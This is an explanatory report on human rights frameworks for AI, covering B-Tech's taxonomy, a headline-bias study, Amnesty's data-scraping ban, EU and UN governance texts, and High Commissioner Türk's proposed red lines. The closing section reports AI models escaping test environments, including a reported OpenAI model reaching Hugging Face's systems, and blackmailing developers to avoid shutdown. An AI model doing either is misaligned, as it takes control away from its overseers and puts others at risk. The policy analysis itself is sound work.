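### Ranking risks and assigning them

In the taxonomy, B-Tech doesn't rank the risks by severity or likelihood, or assign any of the 49 examples to a responsible actor, so a chip supplier, a model developer and a charity with a chatbot all get the same list. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* connects actors to impacts, and Raman and colleagues have tried to rank the risks.

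Raman and colleagues first choose a task in which a model's output could affect someone's rights. They then design measurements of how bad the output is, whom it affects and how often it occurs. Finally, they interpret the results for each right. They also consider at this stage whether anyone could undo the damage, because that depends on the people using the model.

The researchers tested the method on news headlines. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected articles about the claim from 14 news outlets and asked five models to write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instructions. The models explicitly corrected the claim in 53.3% of headlines, cast doubt on it indirectly in 28.2% and did not correct it in 18.5%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest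 share of uncorrected headlines (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick the highest (24.8%). But Claude's uncorrected headlines were the most likely to name the ethnic group, which the researchers counted as an added harm to Haitians.

They also measured whether a headline changed the political slant of the original. Models significantly exaggerated the slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. In their final assessment, the researchers rated the risk to access to information as medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood. They rated the risk to freedom of thought as high in scale, medium in scope and high in likelihood.

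A company could use the method's results to compare products, which it can't do with the taxonomy. The ratings are less well supported than the percentages. A "high" likelihood of harm to freedom of thought is hard to reconcile with shifts in 3.2% of headlines, and it seems to depend on the models mentioning ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. The researchers also used keywords to sort the headlines automatically, and the results matched their own labels only 79% of the time, so the 11-point gap between Claude and Llama may be partly error. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements wouldn't transfer easily to medicine or law. Because they test only outputs, they can't assess harms that occur before a model produces anything, such as those from collecting its training data.

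### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty International considers the collection of training data the main problem. In *Unlawful by design* (2026), a briefing published in May, it argues that standalone generative AI systems based on unlawful web scraping are "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law, and that states should prohibit them. It studied the models behind popular tools, including GPT-3, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. It wrote to all six developers, but only OpenAI and Meta had replied by the time it issued its press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026).

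The argument is that developers intrude on privacy before anyone uses the product, because they copy billions of posts and images, often without the consent of the people who made them or appear in them. A filter on the finished chatbot can't reverse that intrusion. Amnesty adds that larger datasets amplify the racism and sexism already on the web. If the privacy argument is right, a company that starts due diligence after scraping the data has started too late. It also can't properly consult the people affected, because it doesn't know who most of them are.

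The best reply is that scraping can be done lawfully. Article 17 of the ICCPR prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, which leaves room for some interference. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, takes a similar view of EU law in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for public consultation until 30 October. The EDPB thinks developers could rarely obtain consent, but may rely on a "legitimate interest" if they need the data and people's own interests don't outweigh theirs. Developers can tip this balance with safeguards such as skipping sites that forbid scraping, filtering out phone numbers and letting people opt out before collection begins. A developer that gathers public voice recordings for a voice generator without any such safeguards fails the test.

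Unlike B-Tech, the EDPB also assigns responsibility. If a developer hires a firm to scrape on its instructions, the developer is generally the one responsible for the scraping. If it buys a ready-made dataset, the seller and the developer are each responsible for their own use of the data.

Amnesty's text is more cautious than its title. In an extract quoted by The Freelance's *Amnesty International denounces 'AI' breaches of human rights*, it says some tools "risk violating" privacy law, and that this may depend on consent, legitimate interest and whether people can exercise their rights. The proposed ban covers bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data", a qualification the press release leaves out. Under that wording, a developer with good safeguards might escape the ban. The limit to standalone products is also hard to justify. Amnesty exempts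 word processors with optional AI features, but the same model could run both a word processor and a chatbot, intruding equally on the people in its training data.

The two approaches overlap. Honest due diligence could end in a decision not to build a model, since a product's benefits don't excuse the harm it causes. The "smart mix" of measures that the UN B-Tech Project recommends to states includes regulation, which can take the form of a ban. The approaches differ on whether to judge each system separately or prohibit a class of them. The EDPB's safeguards are a good argument for judging separately when a developer is planning a new model. Amnesty's case is strongest for models already trained without such safeguards because, as the EDPB accepts, personal data is not easy to delete from a trained model.

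## How the taxonomy has been used in AI governance

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the taxonomy. A few texts name it, some cite the B-Tech Project in general, and many more discuss the same rights without citing either. Only a text that names the taxonomy is good evidence of its use, because anyone who uses the UDHR and the two covenants to identify AI's risks to people will list privacy, discrimination, free expression and work, even if they have never heard of B-Tech.

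### Texts that name it

Roehrl's brief and Lazzaro's *Fortune* article, both from 2024, show that people outside the project were reading the taxonomy, but neither describes a government or company that changed anything because of it.

The strongest claim of practical use comes from Iverna McGowan, the OHCHR adviser, who told UNRIC that "various actors" working on the implementation of the EU's AI Act had used the taxonomy. She did not say what they used it for or name them, so they could be regulators, companies, consultants or campaigners. She also works for the office that published the taxonomy. Her statement is credible evidence that people consulted it, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy changed a rule or a product.

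The Act requires some public and private organisations to assess AI's impact on fundamental rights before deploying it, and the taxonomy would give them examples of what to look for. But they would need to supplement it, because it has no headings for education, a fair trial or an effective remedy, which are all in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A school or court that relied on the taxonomy alone could miss the rights most relevant to its work.

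### The EU code of practice

Companies that build the most capable models have a separate duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code in several rounds, and later versions gave less weight to fundamental rights.

Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the core list of risks that every signatory would have to assess. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved it to a secondary list for companies to consider, together with other risks to fundamental rights. Four risks stayed on the core list: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation closely matches the taxonomy, which lists it under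 the rights to freedom of thought and to take part in public affairs. Whether or not the drafters consulted B-Tech's list, they did not organise the code around rights.

Their reason was the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination doesn't fit this easily, because much weaker models discriminate too. Civil society groups objected that the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and that an optional assessment lets companies ignore them. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also protested.

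The drafters' reading is defensible, since under the definition a risk that damages rights is systemic only if it also comes from advanced capabilities. Oddly, though, a company could conclude that bias in a model with hundreds of millions of users was not a systemic risk, even if it could affect far more people than the same bias in a small model. Under the Guiding Principles, the number of people affected would count towards the severity of the impact whatever the model's capabilities.

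The final code restored some of what the third draft had removed. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks in their models, but the four core risks are the only ones they must always treat as systemic. Each company therefore largely decides for itself how seriously to take discrimination.

### BSR's assessment

The consultancy BSR has done the most to make B-Tech's approach practical. Whereas B-Tech gave every actor in the value chain the same list of harms, BSR's 2025 assessment of the generative AI value chain applied the Guiding Principles to the different actors and identified the impacts in which each might be involved. BSR also wrote guides for the company staff responsible for this work.

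This makes due diligence more manageable. A firm that supplies labelled data can start with the pay and conditions of the people who label it, while a charity that offers a chatbot can start with what users might ask it. BSR's work is limited evidence of the taxonomy's influence, though, because BSR supported B-Tech's generative AI project from the beginning and so was continuing with the method rather than adopting it as an outsider.

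### Reports at the UN

Ten months after B-Tech launched the taxonomy, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report sorts risks differently from the taxonomy, by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, society, the economy or the environment. This scheme includes human rights but isn't organised around them. The advisory body mainly asked for new institutions, including an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, and the UN has since created both.

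According to McGowan, OHCHR worked with other UN bodies to help set up the panel and the dialogue. The office also reaches lawmakers more directly than through the taxonomy. It gave evidence to Brazil's parliament on its AI bill and has written ten recommendations for governments that want to regulate AI. If a national law resembles B-Tech's advice, this work may explain the similarity better than the taxonomy does.

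The clearest citation of B-Tech in a later UN report is in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. The report examines states and companies that buy or use AI but don't develop it. Three footnotes in its introduction cite the B-Tech project's web pages, but none cites the taxonomy. One of them directs readers to B-Tech for the responsibilities of technology companies, because the report does not cover AI development.

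The main point made by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is that a company remains responsible for respecting human rights when it uses a system that somebody else built. That responsibility would have applied to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) and its chatbot, Tessa. The group also found that many businesses were only beginning to understand how the AI they deploy could affect people's rights.

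It also criticised the two best-known AI laws. The EU's AI Act lets companies export systems banned inside the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each state can decide how far to apply the convention's measures to other companies, so it may offer little help to a person harmed by a company's chatbot.

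OHCHR has returned to the subject twice. Its 2025 report to the Human Rights Council applied the Guiding Principles to technology companies, with a focus on AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's notice *United Nations*, OHCHR recommended that states require due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, that companies set up effective complaint procedures, and that investors favour businesses that respect human rights. OHCHR also drew attention to the often exploitative working conditions of people who prepare data for AI, and encouraged the Council to keep documenting the risks.

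OHCHR's 2026 report is mainly about what states must do. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, describes due diligence that goes well beyond the four steps in the Guiding Principles. OHCHR wants independent audits, monitoring of systems in real use, public registers of the AI that governments operate, and a right to have a human review AI-assisted decisions. It says a state should not deploy a system, or should prohibit that use, if it can't effectively reduce the risk. The office is especially concerned about policing, border control, welfare and military uses.

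CADE reports that OHCHR now expects due diligence to address collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones. This change is important because such harms fit badly into a list of individual rights. An agency that checks welfare decisions one at a time might find each error too small to matter, even though the errors together exclude a whole community.

Both reports come from OHCHR, which runs B-Tech, so their agreement with the taxonomy is unsurprising. It shows that OHCHR has been consistent, but it is not evidence that other organizations have adopted the taxonomy.

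### The Human Rights Council's resolution

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Law professor Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that the Council had passed four earlier resolutions on new digital technologies, but that this is its first detailed one devoted to AI alone. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. Like other Council resolutions, it is not a treaty and doesn't bind companies.

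The Guiding Principles appear in the preamble, beside the two covenants. The Council also called there for human rights due diligence and impact assessments to help states and businesses find and address harm caused by AI. B-Tech recommends the same methods, but the Council could have taken them directly from the Guiding Principles. The preamble also acknowledges OHCHR's work and the July 2026 preliminary report of the new scientific panel. The UN set up that panel to inform policy without prescribing it, so its findings can be used to support demands on companies, but the panel is not supposed to make such demands itself.

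The rights that the resolution names, explicitly or implicitly, are close to B-Tech's ten. This table uses Shany's summary of the text.

| Right in the taxonomy | Closest match in Resolution 63/15 |
|---|---|
| Physical and psychological harm | Freedom from violence and harm |
| Equality | Non-discrimination, including profiling |
| Privacy | Privacy |
| Property | No match |
| Thought | Freedom of opinion |
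| Expression and information | Freedom of expression and access to information |
| Public affairs | Participation in public affairs |
| Work | Decent labour standards |
| Rights of the child | Children, as people in a vulnerable situation |
| Culture | Cultural diversity and languages with few resources |

Of the taxonomy's ten rights, only property has no match, and it has the weakest basis in binding law. The Council also included the environment and access to an effective remedy, two topics that the taxonomy omits. The overlap doesn't show that the sponsors worked from B-Tech's list, because most of these rights are in the covenants that the preamble cites, and "low-resource" languages, the most specific overlap, are a common topic in AI research.

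The Swiss news agency ATS reports in La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) that the text requires human control over any decision involving AI and a ban on applications that don't respect human rights. The Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and the High Commissioner must report within a year. OHCHR could use that report to present B-Tech's more detailed work to governments.

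Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. He had already set out a more ambitious aim in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), his white paper on a dedicated set of rights for the age of AI.

In *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights, which supports human rights defenders at the UN, civil society organisations welcomed the Council's recognition of harm to economic, social and cultural rights and to the environment. They regretted that it said too little about surveillance and about freedom of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination. The taxonomy has a similar weakness. It lists surveillance under privacy but has no heading for assembly or association, which Articles 21 and 22 of the ICCPR protect. Surveillance can also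 restrict freedom of assembly, for example when people stay away from a protest because cameras can identify the crowd.

### Türk's red lines

In a speech to the Council on 7 September 2026, a month before the resolution, High Commissioner Volker Türk called on the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on "red lines", meaning things that the technology must never be allowed to do. These would be stricter than due diligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that he considered AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI had already confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

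Türk also wanted independent checks on safety, and said he would write to AI companies about immediate steps they could take, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). In an open letter a week later, he described voluntary self-regulation by the leading developers as "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a republished UN News story, reports that he called on the states that host those developers to verify what AI systems can do, make companies report serious incidents, and make human rights due diligence compulsory. He said China and the United States in particular should align their rules so that competition between them doesn't lower standards.

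Türk made these demands two days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, with outside evaluation of models and more cooperation between companies. Türk welcomed the proposal but did not think companies should decide by themselves which risks everyone else must accept.

He would keep due diligence and add limits that a company can't weigh against its other priorities. Due diligence starts from impacts on people, whereas a red line against a model escaping its test environment would apply even if the model had harmed nobody. An inspector could therefore enforce it without having to work out whose rights were affected, which would make it easier to apply to the catastrophic risks that the taxonomy handles least well. It would also require governments to have access to the most advanced models and the technical skill to test them, which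 OHCHR cannot provide.

Global Issues reports that Türk still believes AI risks should be judged mainly by their effect on human rights. But he said AI safety must also protect future generations, whom the covenants leave out.
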